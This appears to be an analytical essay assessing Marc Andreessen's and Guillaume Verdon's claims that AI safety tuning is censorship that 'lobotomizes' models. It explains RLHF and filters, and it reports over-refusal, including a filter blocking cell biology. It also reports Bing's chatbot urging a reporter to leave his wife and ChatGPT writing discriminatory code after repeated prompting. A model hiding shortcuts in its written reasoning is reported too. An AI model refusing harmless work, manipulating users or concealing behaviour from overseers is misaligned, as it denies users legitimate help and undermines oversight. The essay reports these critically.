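# Marc Andreessen and effective accelerationists on AI "censorship" and "lobotomized" models

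## How AI models are tuned, and what critics mean by "lobotomized"

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, and Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, object to how AI companies limit what their chatbots will say. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022, and its followers want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Companies impose some of these limits by training a model to refuse certain requests and avoid certain statements, and others by placing instructions and filters around the finished model. Andreessen calls the result censorship and has spoken of "lobotomized" models. Verdon argues that restricting what a model may say also restricts what it can think.

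Andreessen co-created the early web browser Mosaic and co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to his biography on the Lex Fridman Podcast site. The firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the French developer Mistral, and Andreessen sits on the board of Meta, which also trains AI models. He gains if AI products sell widely and regulators leave them alone, but some of the companies he profits from do the tuning he complains about.

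Verdon worked on quantum computing and machine learning at Alphabet, Google's parent company, before he founded Extropic, a start-up that designs a new kind of chip for AI. He led the e/acc movement under the name Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023. A faster build-out of AI would mean more buyers for his chips. Both men's interests are a reason to check the factual premises of their arguments, though they don't make either man wrong.

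### From text prediction to chatbot

A chat model starts with pre-training. The developer collects a vast body of text and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until it predicts each next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) likens the resulting base model to an extremely powerful auto-complete, and holds that a model picks up the great majority of its patterns of reasoning at this stage. A base model has no settled character. It will continue a physics lecture or a forum quarrel, depending on which opening it is given. The paper calls it a "mixture of personas", a blend of everyone whose writing went into the training text.

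Next, people write good replies to sample requests, which can include refusals, and the developer trains the model to predict those replies too. After this, the model tends to answer a question, where a base model might have continued with more questions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows. People compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. From these comparisons the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. In the usual formulation, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

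P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The chat model then writes a great many answers, and the developer adjusts its weights to raise

average score − β × drift

where drift measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those it had before this step. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. A small β lets it chase the score further, including into whatever the score gets wrong. Developers now also use AI judges that work from written principles, and automatic checks for mathematics and code, so the "human" in RLHF covers only part of current practice.

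A company may want its model to be more helpful, to refuse dangerous requests, to sound friendlier or to treat political parties even-handedly. It can pursue all four aims in the same ways, by changing the examples, the raters' guidelines or the judges' principles. Each answer still gets a single score, even if it is accurate but slightly preachy and leaves out half of what was asked. This matters for the dispute because someone who sees only the finished model cannot easily tell which of these aims produced a given change.

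The remaining layers do not change the weights. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives along with every request. Filters are separate programs, often small AI models, that check the user's request, the model's answer or both.

### One request, followed through

The question "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" is about safety, but it shares most of its words with a question from someone who wants to make toxic gas.

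A base model given a household question about bleach and ammonia might answer it, or might continue with more questions in the same style. It hasn't been trained to treat questions about poisons differently. If the example answers used in fine-tuning included refusals of questions about toxic gas, the model may refuse this one too, an error that researchers call over-refusal. RLHF can correct the error if raters mark down empty, cautious replies, which pushes the model towards a plain warning about bleach and ammonia. It can make the error worse if the raters' guidelines tell them to avoid the whole subject.

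A refusal can come from the product built around a model. For example, a furniture shop that uses the model for customer service may have written a system prompt that restricts it to furniture. A filter may also block the question before it reaches the model, or withhold a good answer that the model has already written.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes such an arrangement for the Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Microsoft, the model receives the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the system prompt (which Microsoft calls the "metaprompt") and the top search results together. Classifiers check search queries, prompts and generated responses for harmful content. If they flag something, Bing may withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary web search.

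A company can also answer with a weaker model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that reduced its help on requests about building frontier AI systems without telling users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage in the model's 319-page safety document that disclosed interventions to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such work. Within days Anthropic apologized and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in a second post, Anthropic explained that an invisible safeguard could be narrower and ready sooner, while a visible one takes time to build because users can probe it and it has to be robust.

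To users, most of these cases look alike: the chatbot declines or gives a poor answer. Critics often treat them as one thing, which is easy to do when companies don't explain the cause. When Fable 5's biology filter stopped a question about mitochondria, MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, saw an "eerily familiar censorship script". The user had a fair complaint about over-refusal, but the filter had blocked textbook cell biology, not a political opinion. Fortune (2023) had described the same confusion three years earlier. OpenAI blocked answers to prompts focused on hateful, violent or adult content, and conservative commentators took such controls as evidence of left-wing ideology. A writer at Android Authority found recent Claude models more resistant in conversation and suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safety restrictions to satisfy the US government.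 That may be so, but tuning for tone could equally change how a model argues with its user.

Andreessen gave a simpler explanation in an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, reported by UnHerd. He said that AI companies were "born as censorship machines" and that what users experience is overwhelmingly intentional. The mitochondria case doesn't fit that explanation well. The filter was intentional, but Anthropic almost certainly didn't mean for it to withhold a school biology lesson from a paying customer, since the company gains nothing by doing so.

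### How chatbots came to be "lobotomized"

Lobotomy was an operation, most common in the 1940s and early 1950s, in which surgeons cut connections in the brain's frontal lobes. It left many patients passive and dulled. Users applied the word to two chatbots in February 2023, complaining of a different loss in each.

One was Replika, an app that offers an AI companion. At the start of the month its maker, Luka, began filtering out sexual conversation, and users found their companions abruptly changing the subject. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* described people mourning "lobotomized" partners, including one user who called theirs a "brain damaged husk". Some also thought that ordinary conversation had got worse, but the grief was mostly over a lost personality. Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reported that Luka later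 let customers who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version, so for them the change, unlike a lobotomy, was reversible.

The other was Bing, the chatbot Microsoft launched that month. In long conversations it urged a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife, claimed to be sentient and insisted that its real name was Sydney, which had been an internal code name. Microsoft said the problems tended to occur in sessions of 15 or more questions, according to GeekWire. On 17 February the company limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. In its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft said it did this because very long sessions can confuse the underlying model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

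Both users and the press described Bing's chatbot as "lobotomized". In *Microsoft Has “Lobotomized” Its Rebellious Bing AI*, Tangermann quoted a Reddit user who wrote, "Of course MS lobotomized her." Gizmodo's *Mourn the Death of Sydney, Microsoft’s Lobotomized AI* noted that the chatbot now refused to discuss its real name. Within days Bing was also ending conversations that mentioned "feelings" or "Sydney", according to a Bloomberg story in the South China Morning Post.

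A cap on turns doesn't change the model itself. It could explain one developer's complaint that he could no longer work through a complex coding problem, but not the shorter answers that others reported, or the stock apology Tangermann got whenever he asked for more than simple fact-checking. Microsoft had probably changed the instructions, the filters or the model too. Much of what it did was reversible. The company soon added a switch between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" tones, and by March the caps were 15 turns per session and 150 per day, as Windows Central reported.

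In his article, Tangermann describes asking the restricted Bing whether the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Bing wrongly answered yes; the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004. The chatbot still stated falsehoods under the restrictions, but there is no sign that the restrictions caused this one. Google's rival chatbot Bard had made the same error earlier that month.

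By mid-2023, people were also using "lobotomized" to describe models that seemed less competent than before. In a Hacker News thread titled *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, a programmer wrote that GPT-4 had once solved complex coding problems effortlessly but now struggled to change two lines of a ten-line block, and concluded that OpenAI had "lobotomized" it.

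Impressions like his are weak evidence about tuning. In December 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had grown lazy, and OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November (Dataconomy, 2023). The November update could still have been to blame, but later safety training could not. One developer, Rob Lynch, ran tests in which the chatbot gave shorter answers when told the month was December rather than May. Fortune (2024) noted that other users suspected the older versions had only seemed better because they were new. Users complained again in September 2025, when OpenAI introduced protections for teenagers. Futurism's *Users Are Saying ChatGPT Has Been Lobotomized by a Secret New Update* collected complaints from people who blamed those protections for rambling and false answers, though they were guessing at the cause.

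Andreessen adopted the word in June 2023, on episode 386 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he contrasted a "lobotomized" model with a "free unshackled one". Before tuning, a base model will continue a conspiracy theorist's essay as readily as a chemist's. It has no position of its own to hold back, so it is not the whole and candid mind that Andreessen's contrast suggests.

A better candidate for Andreessen's free model is one that a company has tuned to be helpful and then left without restrictions. One example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic supplies to trusted organizations and which the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* described as Fable 5 without safeguards. A test of the lobotomy metaphor that compares Mythos with Fable 5 would come much closer to measuring the effect of the restrictions than one that compares a base model with a finished chatbot, because the latter also measures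 the effect of the tuning that made the model useful.

### Three claims in one word

People who call a model "lobotomized" may mean that tuning has made it less capable, that tuning has made it less truthful, or that a few people have too much power over what it says. Any of these claims can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Lost ability is the easiest claim to test. A tester can give a model the same harmless problems in mathematics, coding or reading before and after safety tuning, then compare the scores. A clear drop that careful prompting cannot reverse would support the critics, and equal or higher scores would count against them. The tester has to treat refusals separately, because a model that declines the question about cleaning products but answers correctly once the user rewords it still has the knowledge, and the user has lost only convenient access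 to it.

Some critics of tuning believe that this is the normal case. Aydin and colleagues compare today's methods to "putting lipstick on a pig". They argue that models acquire their skills in pre-training, that values are added only superficially afterwards, and that a clever prompt (a jailbreak) can get past them. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called RLHF "a pile of crap". They worry that tuning changes too little, which is nearly the opposite of Andreessen's concern. But a jailbreak that extracts a forbidden answer proves only that the model kept that piece of knowledge. Tuning could still have made the model slightly worse at algebra.

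Testing truthfulness requires questions with known answers, including answers that are unwelcome to one political side or another. The critics would have a strong case if a tuned model asserted falsehoods where the untuned one had been right, if its errors leaned consistently in one political direction, or if its stated confidence stopped matching how often it was right. Their case would be weak if the tuned model proved at least as accurate. Refusals should be counted separately from false answers, because a chatbot that will not discuss a subject withholds something from the user but says nothing false. A base model is also a poor standard of honesty, because it was built to reproduce what people write, including popular errors.

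Benchmarks cannot settle the claim about control, because a model could be capable and accurate even if a few executives decided which subjects it would discuss. The claim depends on who writes the rules, whether the company publishes them, whether users can see when a rule has affected their answer, and whether they can change the setting or switch to a competitor with different rules. Anthropic's hidden safeguard of June 2026 supports the critics on this point, whatever it did to the model's abilities, and so does the less restricted version that only chosen organizations may use. On the other side, Microsoft gave Bing users a choice of tone, Replika gave earlier customers their companions back, and Anthropic gave way within days once outsiders had read the document.

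## Andreessen's argument that AI alignment is censorship

On 3 December 2022, three days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Andreessen tweeted "AI regulation" = "AI ethics" = "AI safety" = "AI censorship" and added that they were all the same thing (screenshot in Global Nerdy, *Marc Andreessen’s bad AI take*). Two minutes later he argued that AI is a tool people use, so "Censoring AI = censoring people" (quoted in The Intercept, 2022).

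Andreessen plainly goes too far in equating alignment with censorship, since an engineer who stops a model from inventing court cases is doing safety work without suppressing anyone's opinion. His reasoning is stronger than that claim. If a word processor refused to type a lawful sentence, most people would say its maker was interfering with the writer. Steven Piantadosi, who studies computation and language at Berkeley, told The Intercept that he didn't think "censorship" applied to a computer program. He is right about the program, but Andreessen was talking about the person using it.

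Unlike a word processor, however, a chatbot composes the text. If it refuses a request, the user can still write the essay themselves and publish it, as a client could if a ghostwriter turned down the job. How much the refusal restricts the user depends on how much they rely on the chatbot and whether they can get another.

Piantadosi had just published his own tests of ChatGPT. He asked it for code to decide whether a person should be tortured, and the code returned yes for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran. When a reporter at The Intercept asked for code to pick out risky air travellers, ChatGPT sometimes refused, calling such a program discriminatory, but wrote it after repeated requests. Piantadosi commented that people choose how to train these models and on what data, so the outputs reflect a company's choices. This applies to the answers a company leaves alone as well as those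 it blocks, so lifting the restrictions would not remove the company's influence.

### The argument of *Why AI Will Save the World*

Six months later Andreessen made a proper argument of it. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, took five common fears about AI in turn and dismissed four of them. His case against alignment comes under the second, the fear that AI will ruin society by producing hate speech and misinformation. He draws on what he saw of the fights over "trust and safety", the work of setting and enforcing rules on what may appear on an online service. The case has four premises and a conclusion:

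1. Some limits on speech are unavoidable. Every country bans some content, and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence, so any service that generates speech will have restrictions.
2. Any framework of limits expands. Once one exists, even for the worst content, government agencies and pressure groups demand ever more suppression.
3. A narrow elite sets the limits. The supporters of both trust and safety and AI alignment come mostly from America's coastal elites, and most people in the world do not share their ideology.
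4. AI will very likely become the "control layer" for everything in the world.
5. So control over what AI may say matters much more than control over social media, and the public should not leave it to that elite.

Fortune pointed out at the time that Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. Nearly all his evidence comes from social media, so his argument depends on AI alignment being similar to social media moderation.

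### What he means by "alignment"

Andreessen writes that the field recently changed its name from "AI safety", the term used by people who feared that AI would kill everyone, to "AI alignment", the term used by people who worry about social harms. This history is wrong, because researchers who feared losing control of advanced AI were already calling their problem alignment by the mid-2010s. His own passage links to a page on aligning AI with human values by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation best known for warning of catastrophe.

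Alignment researchers call a system aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. An aligned model could write propaganda for a government ministry. A model could also discuss any political opinion freely and still be badly misaligned, for instance because it cheats on programming tasks. A company's speech restrictions therefore don't show whether its model is aligned in this sense, and objecting to them is not an argument against alignment research.

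Andreessen's argument has some merit. Companies do use the same training methods for both purposes, and alignment researchers also ask his question, "Whose human values?" But elsewhere in the essay he treats control of the machine itself as a solved problem, writing that people build AI, own it and control it, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, quoted in a list of responses by Leonhard (2023), that it is obviously false that builders completely control any system they build. The Bing chatbot supports Patel's point because it urged a reporter to leave his wife, which Microsoft did not intend.

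Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is infinitely patient, compassionate and helpful. A base model has no such manner, so a company has to train it in, according to somebody's view of good teaching. In marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs observed that Andreessen finds the idea of "harm" incoherent and the idea of "help" perfectly clear. *Wired*'s reply, *Marc Andreessen Is (Mostly) Wrong This Time*, called the assumption that such helpers will be "infinitely knowledgeable" a gigantic stretch, in the excerpt that Leonhard republished. A tutor that is sometimes wrong should at least admit when it is unsure, and a developer has to train for that as well.

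### Whether limits must keep growing

Andreessen writes that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He probably means that the pressure to censor AI is strong and will succeed if nobody opposes it, which is a forecast that evidence can count against. According to UnHerd (2024), he told Bari Weiss in December 2024 that it would happen "by default unless people fight it". If he meant "inevitability" literally, he would have no reason to urge his readers to resist, because if every service must have some limits and every limit leads to endless censorship, AI will be censored whatever anyone does.

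Some evidence supports him. Social media companies added rules through the 2010s, and federal officials pressed them to remove posts about COVID-19. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit over that pressure because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the harm they claimed, so it did not decide whether the pressure was legal.

But the rules have also loosened. Even in 2023 Andreessen allowed for exceptions, which Fortune identified as Twitter and Substack. Elon Musk had rolled back many of Twitter's earlier decisions and let Donald Trump return, while Substack's founders had said they would resist public pressure to suppress voices. In January 2025 Meta, where Andreessen is a director, announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. American law also loosened, over a longer period. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence for a man who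 had circulated leaflets against the draft. Fifty years later it protected even the advocacy of violence, unless the speaker means to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

The courts could push that limit back because the rule was public and anyone convicted under it could appeal. Chatbot users often can't see the rule that stopped them, and they have nobody to appeal to. The slippery slope is a good argument for publishing the rules and letting people challenge them, but a poor one for having no rules, which Andreessen himself thinks is impossible.

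### A narrow elite in a competitive market

A small number of people, many of them in or near San Francisco, decide how the most popular chatbots behave, but it is less clear that they form a single faction. In his notes, Jacobs objects that the people who fear AI are mostly not the people who want speech codes. He gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in extinction risk from AI who is hardly "woke".

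A bigger difficulty comes from Andreessen's own argument, later in the essay, that AI won't cause inequality because a company makes the most money by selling to all eight billion people. If most of those people dislike the coastal elite's values, a company that forces those values on its customers should lose them to one that doesn't. The elite can keep its power only if something holds back competition. Andreessen thinks regulation could do this, because large AI companies will exploit fears about safety to win rules that shut out their rivals. His plan therefore lets big companies and start-ups build as fast as they can and rules out any regulatory barrier to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify.

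The censorship argument depends heavily on the cartel argument. A preachy chatbot is merely annoying if users can switch to a different one, but it seriously restricts what people can find out and write if the government has licensed only two or three suppliers and they all follow the same rules.

Whether a company's choice about its own product can be censorship depends on how the word is used. The First Amendment restrains the government, not companies, and in 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression. The Court has not settled whether a chatbot's answers have the same protection. Ordinary usage is looser, and The Future of Free Speech (2025), a research group that works with Vanderbilt University, studies both public and private control of generative AI as influences on free expression. The word "censorship" fits best where officials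 have pressured the company, and reasonably well where users have no real alternative. For a company that competes with several others and publishes its rules, "editorial policy" is more accurate, even if the policy is bad.

### Laws against harmful uses, and AI for defence

Andreessen accepts one of the five fears, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. The first of his two remedies is to enforce the law. Hacking the Pentagon, stealing from a bank and creating a bioweapon are already crimes, and he says he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is still legal. If somebody finds one, he would ban it.

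Andreessen's second remedy is to give the same technology to defenders working in computer security, biological defence and the hunt for terrorists. He proposes at the end of the essay that governments do this in partnership with private companies. He suggests using cryptographic signatures to counter fake videos. The maker of a video uses a secret key to compute a code from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has been altered since. Signatures don't stop anyone from speaking, though they also can't prove that a video is true or keep unsigned fakes from circulating.

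This is an alternative to restricting models, and for fraud it may often be better, since the police can trace money and courts can order the thief to repay it. It works badly for a bioweapon, because a prosecution would come after the deaths. Andreessen recognizes this and puts prevention first. But a model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious is also preventing a crime, and he never explains why that refusal is censorship while government monitoring of the same person is defence.

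His remedies also don't address some harms. Writing a program that scores travellers by nationality is not a crime, and the most likely buyer is a government. The Intercept noted that the US Department of Homeland Security already used a tool for finding citizens to strip of their citizenship, and that the tool took national origin into account.

### From the manifesto to "a thousand times more dangerous"

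In October 2023, Andreessen published a broader statement of his beliefs, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). It lists "trust and safety" among twelve names for a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, along with "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He also called "speech control and thought control" an enemy and complained that people were using Orwell's *1984* as an instruction manual. He did not apply either remark to AI models. The manifesto's passages on AI are about medicine, productivity and the deaths that delaying AI would cause.

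The manifesto adds no new argument about AI censorship, but in it Andreessen presents trust and safety as part of a hostile movement, whereas he had earlier used it as a cautionary tale. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he would have made a powerful case about the downsides of slowing technology if he had stopped before the "enemies list". The first name on the manifesto's closing list of "patron saints" is @BasedBeffJezos, Verdon's account.

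Weiss interviewed Andreessen a month after Trump won the 2024 election. According to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, Andreessen had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, and he and his wife were small early investors in Weiss's publication.

By then he had a different explanation for the censorship. In 2023 he had blamed governments and activists for forcing companies to tighten their rules step by step. Now, as UnHerd reported, he said that AI companies had watched social media companies take a decade to build a censorship machine and decided to build theirs at the start. He said they were "born woke" and that most of their employees shared those politics. On this account the slippery slope hardly matters, since the companies censored from the start. The remedy changes too. Courts can stop officials from bullying a company,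 but if its employees sincerely hold these views, only customers and competitors can do much about the censorship.

He also called the bias "100% intentional" and cited as proof Google's Gemini, which had produced images of a black George Washington. He is right that AI companies employ people to write policies and train models to follow them. But a deliberate policy can have unintended results, as Anthropic's biology filter did with the question about mitochondria.

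Andreessen told Weiss that political control of AI was a thousand times more dangerous than political control of social media, then raised the figure, rhetorically, to perhaps a million. He based the comparison on the control-layer premise, which he explained more fully than before. He said AI will run the health system, the education system and the government, and that the worst outcome is a world controlled by an AI "that's been programmed to lie". He conceded that AI was not in charge yet.

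The premise is reasonable. A person can ignore a slanted post but not a slanted program that denies their insurance claim. If AI does come to make such decisions, its political slant will matter more than the rules of any social network. But so will its reliability, which undercuts the rest of his argument. A hospital can't use a model with no limits on its output. It needs one that keeps records private, follows instructions and indicates when it lacks the information to answer, all of which takes tuning. The more AI controls, the more reason there is for outsiders to inspect how companies tune it rather than leave it alone.

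By 2026 he was describing AI more optimistically. The summary of his May appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, includes censorship and centralized power among the concerns discussed, along with unemployment, surveillance and China. But it presents AI chiefly as a "universal layer of cognitive augmentation" that gives one person the abilities of a team of experts. A month later, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he argued that many common fears about technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity. People have much less to fear from an AI's maker if they own the AI as a tool that makes them cleverer than if their government runs on it, so the danger depends largely on which kind of layer AI becomes.

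### The government as a judge of bias

David Sacks, whom Trump had just picked as his adviser on AI, shared a clip of the Weiss interview with the words "Make Orwell Fiction Again", according to MRC Free Speech America (2024). On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*.

The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must include these terms, and a supplier that loses a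 contract for breaking them may have to pay for removing its model. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing policies.

The order addresses part of Andreessen's complaint. A government, like any customer, may decide what it buys, and the order places no formal limits on the products that companies sell to the public. The exception for judgments that users can see is sensible because it rewards companies for disclosing their rules.

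By his own standards, though, the rule is also an example of what he warned about. He predicted that officials would try to extend a framework aimed at plainly bad content to cover more. Here officials decide what counts as ideology, and the only dogma they name is one they attribute to their opponents. Developers often sell much the same model to agencies and to the public, so a rule for agencies can easily affect the model the public uses.

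A state official soon went further than the order. Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, pressed AI companies over chatbots that ranked Trump poorly, calling the rankings a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President". Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reported this and argued that, on a traditional reading of the First Amendment, a chatbot's ranking of presidents is none of the government's business. In 2023, Andreessen had linked to a post by Bailey in his passage on the pressure that governments and activists put on social media, the same kind of pressure that Bailey put on AI companies two years later over their chatbots' opinions.

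Critics have noticed that Andreessen complains less about the state now that his own side runs it. He and his business partner Ben Horowitz had supported Trump partly to keep the government away from large AI models. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* charged in 2026 that they said nothing when Trump's administration began to vet those models. It cited reports that officials were furious with Meta for refusing to submit its models before release. As a Meta director, Andreessen may have had reasons to keep quiet in public. His silence doesn't refute his argument, and anyone who accepts that argument should worry at least as much about officials who approve models before release as about a company's policy team.

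Andreessen may be consistent in another way. He told Weiss that every society in history has been an oligarchy, because small elites can organize and large majorities can't. When she asked whether he was a turncoat or had switched to a new oligarchy, he answered "Both," according to The Free Press. If that is his view, he would expect a small group always to decide what AI may say, and his objection to the coastal elite would be that it decides badly. That argument doesn't help someone who trusts neither Trump's officials nor OpenAI's employees, who would do better to ask what checks there are on each group.

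## Verdon's argument that restricting speech restricts thought

Guillaume Verdon doesn't want Trump's officials, OpenAI's employees or any other single group to decide what AI may say. He would rather have many models with many owners, competing to be useful. Like Andreessen, he distrusts concentrated power, but he bases his argument on physics and evolution, and he also argues that the models themselves should have free speech.

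Verdon announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The movement's name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources and has many members who fear an AI catastrophe. That July, Jezos and e/acc's pseudonymous co-founder, @bayeslord, gave a "physics-first view" of e/acc on Substack in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). Another founding post set four goals: harness more energy, grow the population and the economy, create artificial general intelligence, and spread beyond Earth. Speech comes into the theory as a means of reaching these goals.

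### From variance to free speech for models

Verdon gave his fullest account in December 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He follows the physicist Jeremy England in holding that matter tends towards arrangements that are better at capturing energy and giving off heat. Living things are such arrangements, and Verdon counts companies and civilizations too. They last by adapting, which requires variance, meaning a range of versions for competition to select from. He started the movement because he saw people suppressing variance everywhere, including in AI research.

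He has more than once cited the biologist Ronald Fisher in support. In the simplest version of Fisher's result, a population contains several types, each with a share p and a fixed growth rate f. A type's share changes at the rate p × (f − average f), so the faster growers gradually take over. Multiplying each type's change by its f and adding up the results gives

rate of rise in average f = variance of f

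If three equally common types grow at rates of 1, 2 and 3, the variance is 2/3, and the average growth rate starts to rise from 2 at a rate of 2/3. If all three types grow at a rate of 2, the average stays at 2.

The mathematics is sound, but f measures only how fast a type spreads. A chatbot that flatters its users may well spread faster than one that corrects them. Variance between models also matters, and five companies that each restrict their models differently may give users more to choose from than five that release nearly identical models without restrictions. Fisher's result therefore gives Verdon an argument against uniform rules, whether a government imposes them or the leading companies all adopt them, but not against safety tuning as such.

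Verdon draws the link between speech and thought from his own experience. At Alphabet he worked on secret projects that he could not discuss even with colleagues. When he opened an anonymous account, he found that he had been limiting his thoughts as well as his words. He told Fridman that "restricting your speech back propagates to restricting your thoughts". He then applied this to language models, saying that "freedom of speech for LLMs will induce freedom of thought for the LLMs". He expects that such systems will eventually make good points about how to run civilization, and he thinks people should hear them out.

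Fridman worried that one person could then flood the debate with anonymous bots. Verdon proposed certifying human accounts without revealing names and labeling bots, so he accepts at least one rule about machine speech.

### Whether a tuned model is like a person who holds back

A person who keeps quiet at work still has the opinion and can publish it under another name, as Verdon did. Someone who can't safely discuss an idea may stop exploring it, but nobody has altered their brain the way a developer who tunes a model alters the network that produces its answers.

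Verdon's metaphor fits models better than people in one respect. Backpropagation works backwards from a model's output to find how each weight should change. Training a model to avoid an answer can change weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so restricting its speech could damage its reasoning. Researchers would have to measure whether this happens and how large the effect is, because Verdon's experience with an anonymous account can't show either.

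The metaphor doesn't fit filters, because a filter that withholds a finished answer has no effect on how the model arrived at it. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer can leave the reasoning alone and restrict only the reply. Pressure on the reasoning itself can backfire. Google reported in October 2026 that in one training run it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, and the model kept taking shortcuts but mentioned them less often. That is a good reason to leave a model's reasoning unrestricted, but it also shows that a model can stop expressing a habit without losing it.

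Lifting every restriction would not necessarily produce original thought either. Later in the interview, Verdon agreed with Fridman that language models lack a firm grounding in truth. He called them "text extrapolation AI" and said that a model trained on internet text would represent its own uncertainty poorly. He proposed combining them with physics-based AI, his company's field. If he is right, their training data limits their thinking at least as much as their developers' rules do.

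### Markets in place of imposed rules

Verdon says he favours reliability but objects to governments imposing it through rules that large companies help to write. He would instead make whoever deploys an AI system liable for what it does. Businesses would then avoid models that might get them sued, and developers would have to make models that do what customers want. Customers would ask for proof, so independent auditing firms would appear without a law requiring them. When Fridman read him a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, Verdon called the figure arbitrary and said companies would spend whatever they needed to compete.

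Suppose a supermarket chain installs a chatbot under these rules. If the chatbot tells a customer to mix bleach with ammonia, the chain has to pay for the harm. The chain would probably prefer a model that refuses ten harmless questions to one that causes a single poisoning. Liability would therefore lead developers who want its business to tune their models for safety, very likely with some over-refusal.

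Verdon's own example supports the same conclusion. He compared the market's effect on AI to the domestication of wolves, which gave people dogs that are "very aligned". But people got dogs by keeping the tamer animals over many generations, which removed much of the wolf's variance in temperament.

He could reply that today's restrictions come from the developers' ideology, not from their customers. He said something close to this to the physicist Steve Hsu in June 2026, in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He argued that Anthropic was obsessed with building a "singleton", a single AI far more powerful than any other, which the market did not want. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 with its hidden safeguard on AI research. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the company estimated that the safeguard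 would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The episode partly supports Verdon. Customers had not asked for secretly weakened answers, and Anthropic backed down within days. But it kept the restriction on AI research in a visible form, along with the limits on cybersecurity and biology that it had announced. Customers seem to tolerate quite a lot of restriction if the company tells them about it.

They could complain only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in its safety document. Fridman had raised the general problem in 2023, objecting that buyers often lack information and that some sellers act in bad faith. Verdon answered that this is why people need freedom of information, speech and thought. Free speech lets critics spread what they know, but it doesn't make a company tell them anything, whereas a regulation requiring disclosure would.

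Liability has limits too. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from taking a small risk of an enormous disaster. Someone who runs an open model anonymously may never face a court. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* traced the main disagreement between e/acc and its critics to whether one believes in the "inherently aligning behavior of markets". That belief is often reasonable for ordinary products, but much less so for harms that fall on strangers or that no company could pay for.

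Hsu raised a related objection, telling Verdon that people who fear AI would accept as much variance as possible if someone could first make the worst outcomes very unlikely. Verdon replied that nobody can limit the bad extremes without limiting the good ones, because disruptive inventions also come from rare, extreme events. Yet his liability scheme tries to do this by punishing harmful extremes and leaving profitable ones alone. A model that won't help with nerve gas can still help with mathematics. Evolution can also continue after a lineage dies out because others survive, but a disaster that killed everyone would leave nothing to select from.

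### "Neural tyranny"

Verdon told Fridman that one of the biggest existential risks is a few companies and the government controlling AI together, which he calls "neural tyranny". He argued that as people come to rely on language models for the truth, whoever has a monopoly on the models can shape what the public believes by building their own cultural assumptions into them. He also said that "safety is just the perfect cover for centralization of power", because however safe a system is, someone can always demand more control to make it slightly safer.

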